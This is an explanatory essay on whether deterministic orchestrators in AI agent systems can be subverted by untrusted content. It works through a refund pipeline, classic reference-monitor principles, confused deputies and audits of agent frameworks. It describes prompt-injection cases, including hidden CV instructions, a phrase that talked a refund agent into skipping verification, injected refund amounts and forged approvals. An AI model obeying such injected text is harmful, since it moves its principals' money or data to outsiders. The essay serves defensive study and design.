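# Can a deterministic orchestrator be subverted by the content it merely routes?

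## What the orchestrator does and why it is thought immune

*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an AI agent as software that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The models are language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. A tool is a function that the system can run, such as a database search or a payment. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), points out that the model only produces text, and another program has to turn that text into an action.

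The orchestrator is the program that passes content between models, tools and users and decides which step runs next. The security firm Quarkslab illustrates its role with a medical assistant. When a patient types a question, the application, which is the orchestrator, manages the patient's session and sends the model the question along with each available tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model may return ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and argument values (here, the name of a record-lookup function and a patient number). The call remains a request until code runs the function against the patient database. The code then returns the result.

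Either a language model or a programmer can set the order of steps in a system. In a model-directed design, the orchestrator runs whichever tool call the model returns, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats until the model stops requesting tools. In the other design, a programmer writes the sequence in advance and the model fills in particular steps. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* makes the same distinction between workflows that follow "predefined code paths" and agents that control their own process. An orchestrator that follows a programmer's sequence can be deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input and state, with no language model in its decisions.

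Real products mix the two designs. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, which represents a business process as a graph. Each node is a task, and each edge is a permitted move from one task to another. Some edges carry a validation gate that must pass before the process continues. Inside a node, a language model can work fairly freely. Agentforce also uses small fine-tuned models, of roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters, to route requests. The gates are deterministic in the sense above, but these routing decisions are not.

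### A shop's refund pipeline

Suppose a shop handles refund requests with a fixed program, the orchestrator. When a customer's email arrives, the orchestrator passes the text to a language model, which extracts three values: the order number, the account to pay and the amount. Fixed code checks these values and calls the refund tool. A summary of the case, drawn from the email, appears on a web page that staff read. Order 1001 cost £80.

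The orchestrator can apply the two checks Brooker uses as an illustration: a refund may not exceed the original purchase price, and each order gets at most one refund. If a request fails either check, the orchestrator sends the case to a member of staff. So when the model returns £800 for order 1001, the code compares that with the £80 purchase price and rejects it, and will do so every time, however well written the email is.

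The shop is the user of this pipeline, since it owns the money and sets the rules. The customer is an outsider, so the email is untrusted content, meaning text or data that an outsider can write. Most places where a business keeps information contain such content. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) lists support tickets, scraped web pages, PDFs, email signatures and product reviews. Anything that a model derives from untrusted content is untrusted too. In RK's example, a model summarises an outsider's document and passes the summary to a second agent with write access to a production system, which in effect lets the outsider influence that system. In the refund pipeline, the order number, account and amount are still untrusted after they are extracted into separate fields, and so is the summary on the staff page.

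### Prompt injection and the models' weakness

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes how an agent that reads an email or a web page may follow instructions hidden in it. Those hidden instructions are a prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds invisible text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. Security engineers call this an indirect injection because the attacker never uses the AI system and only writes something it will later read. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model.

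David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the weakness to one in databases. Attackers used to insert commands into database queries through ordinary form fields. Programmers can now prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions and an outsider's email as one stream of text, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but David C doubts that it will ever remove the problem as parameterised queries did.

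Training has made models much better at resisting indirect injection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own automated tests, up from 96.23%. About one attack in five hundred still succeeds, and an attacker who can send one email can usually send many. Other tests give higher failure rates. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks built by the security vendor PromptArmor, records successful attacks in 7.6% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the most resistant model on its list. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different attacks and tasks. Neither justifies relying on the model's judgment alone to protect the shop's money.

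### Who holds that fixed checks cannot be talked round

Mui illustrates the case for fixed code with a refund agent. During a security test, a Salesforce engineer typed the phrase "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted it as proof of identity and prepared to pay the refund. The engineer used no special technique, and the model interpreted the sentence as a reader plausibly might. Salesforce then moved the decision into the graph, which allows refund authorization only after a verification function returns success. Mui writes that the phrase no longer works "because there is no longer anything to persuade."

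Many people who build or test these systems take the same position. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning and states, "Model manipulation cannot bypass these controls." A team at the chip maker NVIDIA that attacks AI agents to test them found that instructions in the prompt, and second models acting as judges, routinely failed. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* therefore makes deterministic controls the first line of defence. David C gives similar advice for the British government. The engineer Nik Kale is perhaps the bluntest, writing in SC Media's *After the identity fix*: "The model can be confused, manipulated, or wrong. The session state cannot be." Researchers have also built the idea into working systems. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, places a reference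 monitor, which checks every action against a policy, between the agent and everything it can affect.

O'Reilly's *Beyond prompt injection* explains why the position is plausible. Recognising a disguised instruction is an open-ended problem because the attacker can always rephrase it, whereas checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. If fixed code checks only the limit, the attacker's wording can't affect the result. Using a second model to judge whether the payment "looks dangerous" would bring the original weakness back.

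O'Reilly attaches two conditions. The request must reach the check as a typed tool call, with the amount in its own field, since only another language model could interpret a free-text request. The check must also compare the amount with the business's own records, not with claims in the email. The refund pipeline meets both conditions if the £80 comes from the shop's order database.

Some experimental evidence also supports this view. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) gave two small open models 12 tools and 13 office and industrial tasks, and planted injections in the material the models read. A deterministic monitor allowed only calls that fitted the user's task. The models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attack episodes, and the monitor let it through in 1.3% and 7.7%.

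The same researchers also simulated a model and varied how readily it obeyed injected instructions. When the only defence was a warning in the prompt, attack success rose from 2.2% to 98.2% as the simulated model became more gullible. Behind the monitor, it rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. The simulation assumes a formula for gullibility, and the real models tested were far weaker than current ones and faced a fixed set of attacks. Still, the results fit the position's prediction that a more gullible model severely weakens a prompt-based defence but only slightly weakens a fixed check.

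### The immunity argument in five premises

Most of these writers claim only that manipulating the model does not change the result of the check, and several add reservations. Brooker notes that the tools behind the check must themselves resist misuse, and AWS lists older security flaws that carry over into agents unchanged. In the stronger immunity argument, a deterministic orchestrator contains nothing that text can persuade, so the content it routes cannot subvert it. This inference requires five premises.

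1. Every call that the rules permit is one that the user authorized. For the refund pipeline, this means that any refund within the purchase price, on an order with no earlier refund, is a refund that the shop meant to pay. The premise looks reasonable because the shop wrote the rules to express its own wishes.

2. The orchestrator's own code treats content only as data. It copies, stores and compares the email and the extracted values, and no part of them ever acts as an instruction to it. Code that moves a string of characters from one field to another has no need to interpret the string, so this can seem true almost by definition.

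3. Every program that receives the content also treats it only as data. The refund tool receives an account and a number. The staff member's web browser receives a summary and displays it. If neither program does anything else with the text, it stays harmless all the way along.

4. Content cannot reach the orchestrator's settings, checks or code. The purchase-price rule lives in a file that the shop's developers control, and customers have no access to that file. O'Reilly makes this separation part of the design: the rules sit entirely outside the model, under version control.

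5. Content cannot influence which steps run or with what values. The programmer fixed the sequence before the email arrived. A short note, *Use code for control flow, agents for reasoning*, comes close to this premise with the remark that injected instructions "can't impact execution paths that aren't in the graph." The premise is broader than the remark, because it also covers the choice among paths that the graph does contain, and the values that travel along them.

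The premises are independent. A shop could write perfect refund rules and still display the summary on a badly built web page, or build the page well and leave the rules file where an outsider can change it. The absence of a language model means the orchestrator will not misread a sentence the way the early Salesforce agent did, but it doesn't establish any of the premises, so each needs its own support.

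### Four meanings of "subverted"

People who disagree about whether a deterministic orchestrator can be subverted often mean different events. At least four should be named separately, and each would look different to the shop.

| What happens to the orchestrator | How it would look in the refund pipeline | Premises that exclude it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It runs an attacker's code | Part of an email executes inside the orchestrator, with access to everything the orchestrator can reach | 2 and 4 |
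| It misuses its authority | The orchestrator pays £80 for order 1001 to someone with no right to the money, and every check passes | 1 |
| It carries harm to a later program | The orchestrator delivers the summary unchanged, and text inside it acts as code in a staff member's browser | 3 |
| It is steered among permitted choices | The wording of an email brings about an automatic refund where the shop would have wanted a person to look, or £80 where £10 was due | 5 |

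Authority here means what a program is able and permitted to do. The orchestrator can move the shop's money, so a customer who cannot might want to borrow that power. Security researchers call a program that lends its authority this way a confused deputy.

Running an attacker's code is the most serious of the four, because the orchestrator then no longer does what its programmer wrote. Many engineers have this in mind when they call fixed code safe. The other three can happen while the orchestrator follows its program exactly, and a log of its steps might show nothing unusual. Premise 4 matters to more than one row of the table, because an outsider who could raise the refund limit could collect £800 for order 1001 without running any code.

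Steering is the hardest of the four to classify. A customer who exaggerates the damage to a kettle and gets the full £80 has influenced the outcome through the email, but customers did the same to human clerks, and shops tolerate some of it. An injection that makes the model report £80 when the customer's complaint supports only £10 leaves the same entry in the refund records.

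## What a reference monitor requires beyond determinism

Security engineers have had a standard for checks like the shop's two refund rules since 1972. The US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different security clearances or none, and asked a panel of specialists how to do it safely. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) presented the panel's answer, which centred on the reference monitor, the kind of check that *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* places around an agent. The study gave three requirements for building one.

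### The user as attacker

Until then, the Air Force had protected its computers mainly by keeping outsiders away from them. It guarded the buildings and communication lines, and cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine. That approach stopped working once people without clearance shared the machine, so Anderson's panel planned for a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to seize control of the system. The operating systems of the time gave little protection against such a person, because their designers had assumed any violation would be an accident.

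The panel proposed a monitor to check every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program. A table lists the kinds of access, such as reading or writing, that each user or program is allowed for each item, and the monitor blocks any attempt that the table doesn't list.

A customer who emails a shop can't run programs on its computers, so they have far less to work with than the malicious user. Some Air Force systems similarly restricted their users to queries or a fixed set of transactions. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) judged that such restrictions reduce the threat but don't eliminate it, because the user can still search for flaws with misplaced commands, nonsensical values and unexpected interruptions. In the refund pipeline, a request for minus £80 would be a nonsensical value, but it passes the price check because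 it is less than £80.

### Three requirements, and three principles from 1975

Anderson wrote that the mechanism "must be tamper proof", "must always be invoked", and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that are demonstrably complete. An attacker who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything. If some programs can bypass it, security depends on those programs too, and they must be just as tamperproof and analysable. It must be small because someone has to establish that it works in every case. Anderson didn't think that hiring "tiger teams" to attack the system could establish this. If they find no flaws, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

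Anderson's three requirements do not include determinism. His example of a failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, which failed all three even though it was conventional code with no language model. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while doing work for a user, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and attack teams had already broken into it.

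*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles. Complete mediation, fail-safe defaults and economy of mechanism bear most directly on Anderson's requirements. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers normal operation, start-up, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance. A program that stores an earlier decision to save time must update it when permissions change. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

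Under fail-safe defaults, a program refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in the rules will then usually block a legitimate request, and somebody will complain. If the program instead allows whatever no rule forbids, a mistake lets an attacker in and may go unnoticed. Suppose the order database fails to return a price for order 1001. Code that rejects a refund only when the amount exceeds the price may pay it, because there is no price to exceed. Fail-safe code pays only when it has a price and the amount is within it, so it refuses the refund.

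Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that ordinary use rarely reveals an unwanted path to protected data, since ordinary users don't try improper paths. People have to find these paths by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

Determinism isn't among the eight principles either. Saltzer and Schroeder offer them as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also caution that designers who attend only to protection mechanisms, especially ones that no attack could beat even in principle, may come to trust the whole system more than they should. This caution applies closely to the immunity argument. The price check is unbeatable in this sense, since no wording will make £800 less than £80, but it is only one comparison in a much larger system.

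### A fixed function with an input that someone else chooses

The orchestrator can be written as a function:

output = f(t, u)

Here t is the trusted input, such as the shop's order records, and u is the untrusted input, which in this case is the order number, account and amount that the model extracted from the email. The output is either a payment or a referral to staff. Determinism means that f gives exactly one output for each pair of t and u. It doesn't limit who chooses u. With the shop's records held constant, an outsider who controls u can obtain any output in the set

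R(t) = { f(t, u) : u is an input that an outsider can supply }

For order 1001, the two checks remove from this set every payment above £80 and every payment after the first. They still allow a payment of any amount from 1p to £80.00 to any bank account, which makes 8,000 possible payments per account. An injection that controls the model's answer selects one of them, and f then behaves as its programmer intended.

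Independence from untrusted input is a stronger property. It holds when f(t, u) = f(t, u′) for every pair of untrusted inputs u and u′, so that nothing an outsider writes can change the output. The fifth premise of the immunity argument, that content cannot influence which steps run or with what values, is a claim of independence, which determinism doesn't imply. The premise is false for the refund pipeline, which the shop designed to take the account and amount from the email. A fully independent pipeline would be useless because it would respond identically to a refund request and a thank-you note. The practical aim is to keep unacceptable outputs out of R(t), and formal definitions of integrity are attempts to specify which outputs those are.

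AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* similarly notes that hard-coding a sequence of steps removes uncertainty about their order, but that using a model's output at any step "can open up the same risks."

Software for running long workflows often requires determinism, for a reason unrelated to attackers. Microsoft's *Orchestrator code constraints* explains that its Durable Functions service rebuilds a workflow's state by running the orchestrator again, perhaps many times. The code must take the same path each time, so it may not read the clock or generate random numbers directly. AWS has the same rule for its durable functions. Microsoft's service saves results from outside the orchestrator and reuses them during replay. Microsoft describes these saved results as "always safe for replay", meaning that they will not change between runs. If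 an injection produced one of them, every replay will reproduce it.

### What determinism does buy

Determinism helps mainly with the requirement that people can analyse and test the mechanism. If a refund of £80.01 fails the price check in a test, it will fail in production, provided the records are the same. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a monitor for agents' tool calls, and matches it to the three classical requirements. ARM is the only route to the tools, and it runs in a separate process from the model. Determinism contributes only to the third requirement, for which ARM has four layers of rules that behave deterministically and that engineers can analyse one at a time.

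Fixed rules also allow proofs, which cover more cases than any set of tests. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have been able to place such rules between agents and tools since March. They write the rules in Cedar, a language without loops or stored state, so software can turn a policy into a formula and analyze every possible request. In AWS's example, a shop bars bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an administrator adds a condition that limits the bar to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. A tester might never try that order, but the analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that use the command line. Its policy engine is verified in Lean, a language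 for computer-checked proofs. The verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor, which avoids the errors a programmer might make when rewriting it.

Repeatability helps attackers too. An injection may work on a language model once in several hundred attempts, but an input that exploits a flaw in deterministic code works every time the code is in the same state.

The orchestrator is immune to persuasion because it contains no language model, not because it is deterministic. A language model that always chooses the most likely next token is nearly deterministic, and it will still follow injected instructions. An orchestrator made of ordinary code is usually deterministic and free of language models, so it is easy to credit determinism with the immunity.

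Experiments on orchestrators that are language models show that immunity to persuasion is a real advantage. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave such orchestrators four subordinate agents, one of which had a risky goal. On average, the orchestrators acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another agent contradicted it, and each of the 16 systems tested did so in at least 48.0%. Swapping the labels that showed each agent's model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrators obtained the risky response. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models, all now old, could leak private records through an orchestrator even though the database enforced its access rules throughout. But replacing the model that chooses the next agent isn't enough. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha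 and Shmatikov, 2025) included a system in which agents took turns in a fixed order, and it resisted attack no better than the model-directed ones. Its agents were still language models, and it could still run code.

### Mechanism and policy

A monitor can meet all three requirements and still approve a payment that the shop never meant to make, because it enforces whatever policy its owner wrote. Anderson described the checking mechanism as a device for containing programs, "not a model of secure computing", and wanted designers to specify separately what the system was for, whom it should resist and what each user could do. The first premise of the immunity argument, that the user authorized every permitted call, is about this specification, so neither determinism nor a perfect mechanism supports it.

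*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor whose core has proofs in Lean, and identifies what those proofs don't cover. In its main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. The monitor checks the text's classification, the address and the number of attempts. If a compromised company directory supplies the wrong address for Alice, the monitor correctly enforces delivery to that address. If the policy's author forgets to require that the text come from the report, the agent can send Alice unrelated public text. Where the policy requires a reviewer's approval, the monitor can confirm that the approval exists but not that the reviewer judged well.

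Even a small policy change can be hard to assess. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor checks these permissions in that order. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again with the second. The change has blocked legitimate work and allowed something previously forbidden, even though the monitor enforced both versions of the policy exactly. Shivakumar and colleagues built checks for such revisions and tested them on 51 examples. The checks certified all 21 revisions that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision that preserves workflows can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report breaks no workflow but lets the agent send a second copy.

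Analysis of this kind can find rules that conflict or that allow everything, but it can't reveal that the shop forgot to restrict the account unless someone first states that requirement. Some requirements are hard to state. *Kairos* (2026) argues that whether an action is authorized often depends on where information came from and what the user intended, which a monitor can only approximate. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. At the shop, no database records whether a dented kettle warrants £10 or £80. Missing or loose rules seem to matter a good deal in practice. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), which tests agent designs against a formal definition, most insecure verdicts involve an injected call that the monitor allowed.

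### The refund pipeline against the three requirements

The refund checks are tamperproof only if outsiders cannot alter the code, the rules file or the records that the checks read. If a customer-service tool lets text from an email update the price of order 1001, for example, the check will compare the refund an attacker requests with a price the attacker set. The list of past refunds needs the same protection, because removing an entry would permit a second refund. The checks should also run in a separate process from any component an attacker might take over. Agenra separates its monitor from the agent inside a single Python process, and Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. Only a code audit can establish whether a real orchestrator meets these requirements.

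For the checks to always be invoked, every refund must pass through them, whatever started it. A shop is likely to have several routes to a payment: a job that retries after a network failure, a screen where staff issue refunds by hand, perhaps a script that refunds a batch of faulty kettles. If any of these contacts the payment provider directly, the two rules don't apply to it. AWS describes the same limit in its own product, which enforces policy only on tool traffic that passes through its gateway. The shop could close the other routes by giving the payment provider's credentials only to the checking program. It would also have to ensure that the refund tool does nothing except refund, because, as *Kairos* notes, a monitor at the tool call can check only the actions an agent declares. The summary on the staff page doesn't pass through either check.

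Timing can defeat the one-refund rule even when every request goes through it. Suppose two emails about order 1001 arrive together and the orchestrator handles them in parallel. It may check both requests before it records either refund, and then both pass. Agenra's monitor uses up a permission before the tool runs, and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. Its proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time. The shop would need to record the refund as part of the check, so that the second check finds the entry. It would also need to accept that staff will sometimes have to sort out a failed payment.

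The requirement that the mechanism be small applies not only to the two rules, which take a few lines, but to all the code that could make them give a wrong answer. That includes the code that turns the text "80.00" into a number, the database library and the framework that runs the steps. Even in Agenra, the proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and carries messages, or the Lean compiler. If the refund rules sit inside a large orchestrator and share its memory, a flaw anywhere in the orchestrator may affect them, much as with GCOS III. A small separate program would leave less code to get right. AWS also favors separation because checks scattered through the code of many tools become hard to audit.

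Anderson's design also assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times, which the three requirements don't ensure. AWS's discount rules take the customer's status from a login token that the model can't alter, and only the order details from the model's tool call. The refund pipeline has no such token. It receives an email containing an order number, and neither of its checks compares the sender, or the account to be paid, with the person who bought the kettle.

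## How a program that follows its rules can misuse its authority

Around 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing information because a user had one of its programs write over a file that the program was allowed to change but the user was not. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and calls it "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. The program was a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. It did no reasoning, so nobody could have persuaded it to misbehave. This makes the case a clean test of the immunity argument's first premise, that the user authorized every call the rules permit. Tymshare corresponds to the shop in the refund pipeline, and the person running the compiler corresponds to the customer.

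### A compiler with two sources of authority

The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the billing file, BILL.

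Somebody learned the name of the file BILL and gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license for SYSX and opened the file.

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. It could refuse to write in other directories, but people had good reasons to put their output there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the license, although nobody had changed the code.

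In Hardy's analysis, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources. Whoever ran it lent it their permissions, and Tymshare gave it the license. Its programmers intended it to use the user's permissions for debugging output and the license for statistics. But the compiler could not specify which authority applied when it asked to open a file, so the operating system approved any request that either one allowed.

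The refund pipeline has the same structure. The authority comes from the shop, and the account number comes from the email. When the orchestrator calls the payment provider, the provider recognises the shop's credentials and pays. An outsider needs no authority to write an account number in an email, just as Tymshare's user needed none to type the name BILL.

### Capabilities

Tymshare first tried letting programs choose which of their two authorities to use. If the compiler opened BILL with the authority of the person running it, the request would fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission made some previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one.

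Hardy concluded that the system should use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and grant the right to use it. Under this design, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who knows only the name BILL has no capability for that file to give. The compiler uses each capability for its intended purpose, and the operating system no longer has to work out whose authority applies. Capabilities replaced so many separate mechanisms that his company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, although Hardy had expected the tokens to take up most of the system's storage.

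The shop could adopt the idea by sending every buyer a refund link that contains a long random code. The shop's records would tie the code to one order, the card used to pay for it and a maximum refund of £80. A refund request would carry the code instead of an account number, and the money could go only to that card. An outsider who knows only the number 1001 couldn't work out the code. Anyone who has the code could use it, including a thief with access to the buyer's inbox, but the money would still go back to the buyer.

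### Proxy servers that lend their identity

Confused deputies without a language model also occur in software that connects AI applications to outside services. Much of this software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about proxy servers, which connect many client programs to one outside service, such as a calendar provider. A proxy may use one fixed identity with that provider for all its clients. Once a user has approved the proxy, the provider may remember the approval and stop asking. If the proxy also lets unknown programs register themselves and doesn't ask the user to approve each one, an attacker's program can use the earlier approval to gain access to the user's account.

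The provider recognises the proxy, just as Tymshare's operating system recognised the compiler, but has no information about who is using the proxy. The guidance therefore requires the proxy to keep its own record of the clients each user has approved, and to ask the user before contacting the provider on behalf of a new one. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated this form of self-registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

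Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, show how common such intermediaries are. They found 7,973 live servers and could fully test the login process of 119. Of these, 81 acted as intermediaries to another service, and all 119 had at least one confirmed flaw. Many of the flaws were ordinary login mistakes, not confused deputies. The 119 aren't a random sample, because the researchers had to exclude servers that required manual registration or restricted access to a company's own staff.

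### What agent frameworks check before running a tool

Developers often build an orchestrator on a framework, which supplies the code that receives a tool call from the model and runs the tool. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of specific versions of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to a payment company's services. Mellafe Zuvic checked whether any code compares the actual argument values in the model's tool call with a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if they violate it.

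All three products control tool exposure, meaning which tools a model may name at all. The audit calls this "capability gating", although it has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. None of the three provides per-call authorization by default, which would decide whether a particular call, with its argument values, is allowed at that moment. In the refund pipeline, tool exposure determines whether the model may request a refund, but not whether the shop should pay £80 to a particular account for order 1001.

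By default, LangChain takes the tool's name from the model's output, looks it up in a table and calls the matching function with the model's arguments. It usually checks the form of the arguments first, for example that the amount is a number and the account is a string, but an outsider's account number is also a valid string. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but their return values don't stop it. LlamaIndex likewise confirms that the named tool exists and then runs it. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and an access key that can restrict what the agent does, and within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount, currency and customer. Stripe's servers may apply further checks, which the audit didn't cover.

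To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic sent a prepared tool call through LangChain's normal path to a simulated merchant account. LangChain ran the call, which replaced the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. A similar test of LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit describes a design choice, unlike LangChain's serialization flaw, which was an error in the framework's own code. The frameworks leave authorization to the developer, who can add a check or a human approval step. In *Delegation Without Trust*, a second group (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reached the same conclusion about an overlapping set of products. They tested LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorization in any of the three. They found only partial coverage in the MCP specification. They work for a company that sells an authorization product, so they have an interest in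 finding a gap, but they also point out that none of the three frameworks claims to provide authorization.

The missing check matters more when the model is easy to manipulate. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 inexpensive ones attempted the attacker's action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A shop that processes thousands of emails a day has good reason to choose a cheap model. The test used one person's set of attacks, and some of the models are old.

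### ScopeGate's checks

Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a deterministic program that stands between the model and the tools. The operator writes its policy, and no model may supply any part of it. An injection can therefore change the account in a tool call but not the list of accounts that ScopeGate compares it with. The program applies these stages in order:

1. **Scope.** It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list, including misspelled versions of permitted names.

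2. **Authorization.** It compares restricted arguments, such as the account, with the values that the policy permits. The audited frameworks have no default equivalent of this stage.

3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and a limit. This stage would catch the request for minus £80 that passes the shop's own price check.

4. **Idempotency.** A tool that moves money can require a unique key for each operation, so that the payment system can recognise a repeated request. The key must come from trusted code and not from the model. ScopeGate confirms only that a key is present, so another program still has to detect the repetition.

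5. **Default deny.** It allows a call only after every earlier stage has passed. An error during the check also leads to a refusal.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks in one test, including some that used invisible characters, values of the wrong type or strange amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then let a language model try for 40 rounds, telling it the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none succeeded. Nine other attempts were malformed, and ScopeGate allowed the remaining two, which were legitimate calls. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

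The program's designer ran these tests, which are small and can't rule out an attack nobody thought of. The code for the authorization stage is better evidence than the zeros in the test results. It checks whether a value is in a list, and a reader can confirm in a few minutes that an unlisted account will fail the check.

The money stage shows why even code this simple should be tested. An earlier prototype refused any amount greater than the limit. NaN ("not a number") is a special value that represents the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another value returns false, so the prototype let NaN through. The corrected code requires the amount to be finite and within the range, so it refuses NaN. This is a fail-safe default, like refusing a refund when the purchase price is missing.

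### Four refund calls

The shop can't use ScopeGate with one fixed list of all its customers' accounts, because that would let one customer collect the refund for another's order. Suppose instead that trusted code prepares a policy for each order, which permits refunds only to the account that paid and only up to the purchase price, £80 for order 1001. The order number still comes from the email, so a stranger could ask for a refund on someone else's order, but the money would go to the buyer. Now consider four calls, each with a valid key.

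| Call | Amount and account | What happened to the kettle | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £80 to the account that paid | The customer returned it | Allowed |
| B | £80 to an outsider's account | The customer returned it | Refused at authorization |
| C | NaN to the account that paid | The customer returned it | Refused at the money ceiling |
| D | £80 to the account that paid | The customer still has it | Allowed |

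ScopeGate examines the tool name, the arguments, the trusted key and the policy, all of which are identical in calls A and D. Because ScopeGate is deterministic, it must make the same decision on both. Adding more rules about the same fields won't help, since any rule that refuses D will also refuse A. The shop never meant to pay for a kettle that the customer kept, so the first premise is false for this pipeline even with the stricter checks. The same thing could happen without an attack if a dishonest customer wrote that the parcel was in the post.

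The check has to read something that differs between the two calls to tell them apart, such as a warehouse record showing that the kettle arrived. The source of that fact matters. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an authorization decision should combine a record of who granted the authority with a record of where the content behind the request came from. In call D the authority is valid, but the only evidence of a return is the customer's own statement. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar principle by blocking tools that change data until facts confirmed by other tools satisfy the policy's conditions. It uses a language model to judge whether the conditions hold, but the shop wouldn't need one because ordinary code can look up a warehouse scan.

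The scan would catch call D, but not a customer who returns a box with a brick in it. The check can use only facts that somebody has recorded, and if the shop refunds broken kettles without asking for them back, there is no scan to look up.

Limits on single calls also miss harm that builds up over several calls. If the £80 ceiling applies to each call and nobody subtracts earlier refunds, two refunds of £50 on order 1001 will both pass. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified how to limit the combined effect of many calls as one of the field's two main unsolved problems.

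### A forged approval in a fixed pipeline

Some systems add a reviewing agent that must give its approval before the next agent acts. The orchestrator passes this approval along as data, which an attacker may be able to forge. In September 2026, Safin, Zisad and colleagues tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a system with four components. A deterministic Supervisor, which used no language model, ran the other three in a fixed order. A Researcher retrieved documents, a Validator decided whether to approve the task, and an Executor changed a database built from 1,000 email records. The researchers used 60 tasks, 24 of which were unsafe, and repeated the main experiments three times.

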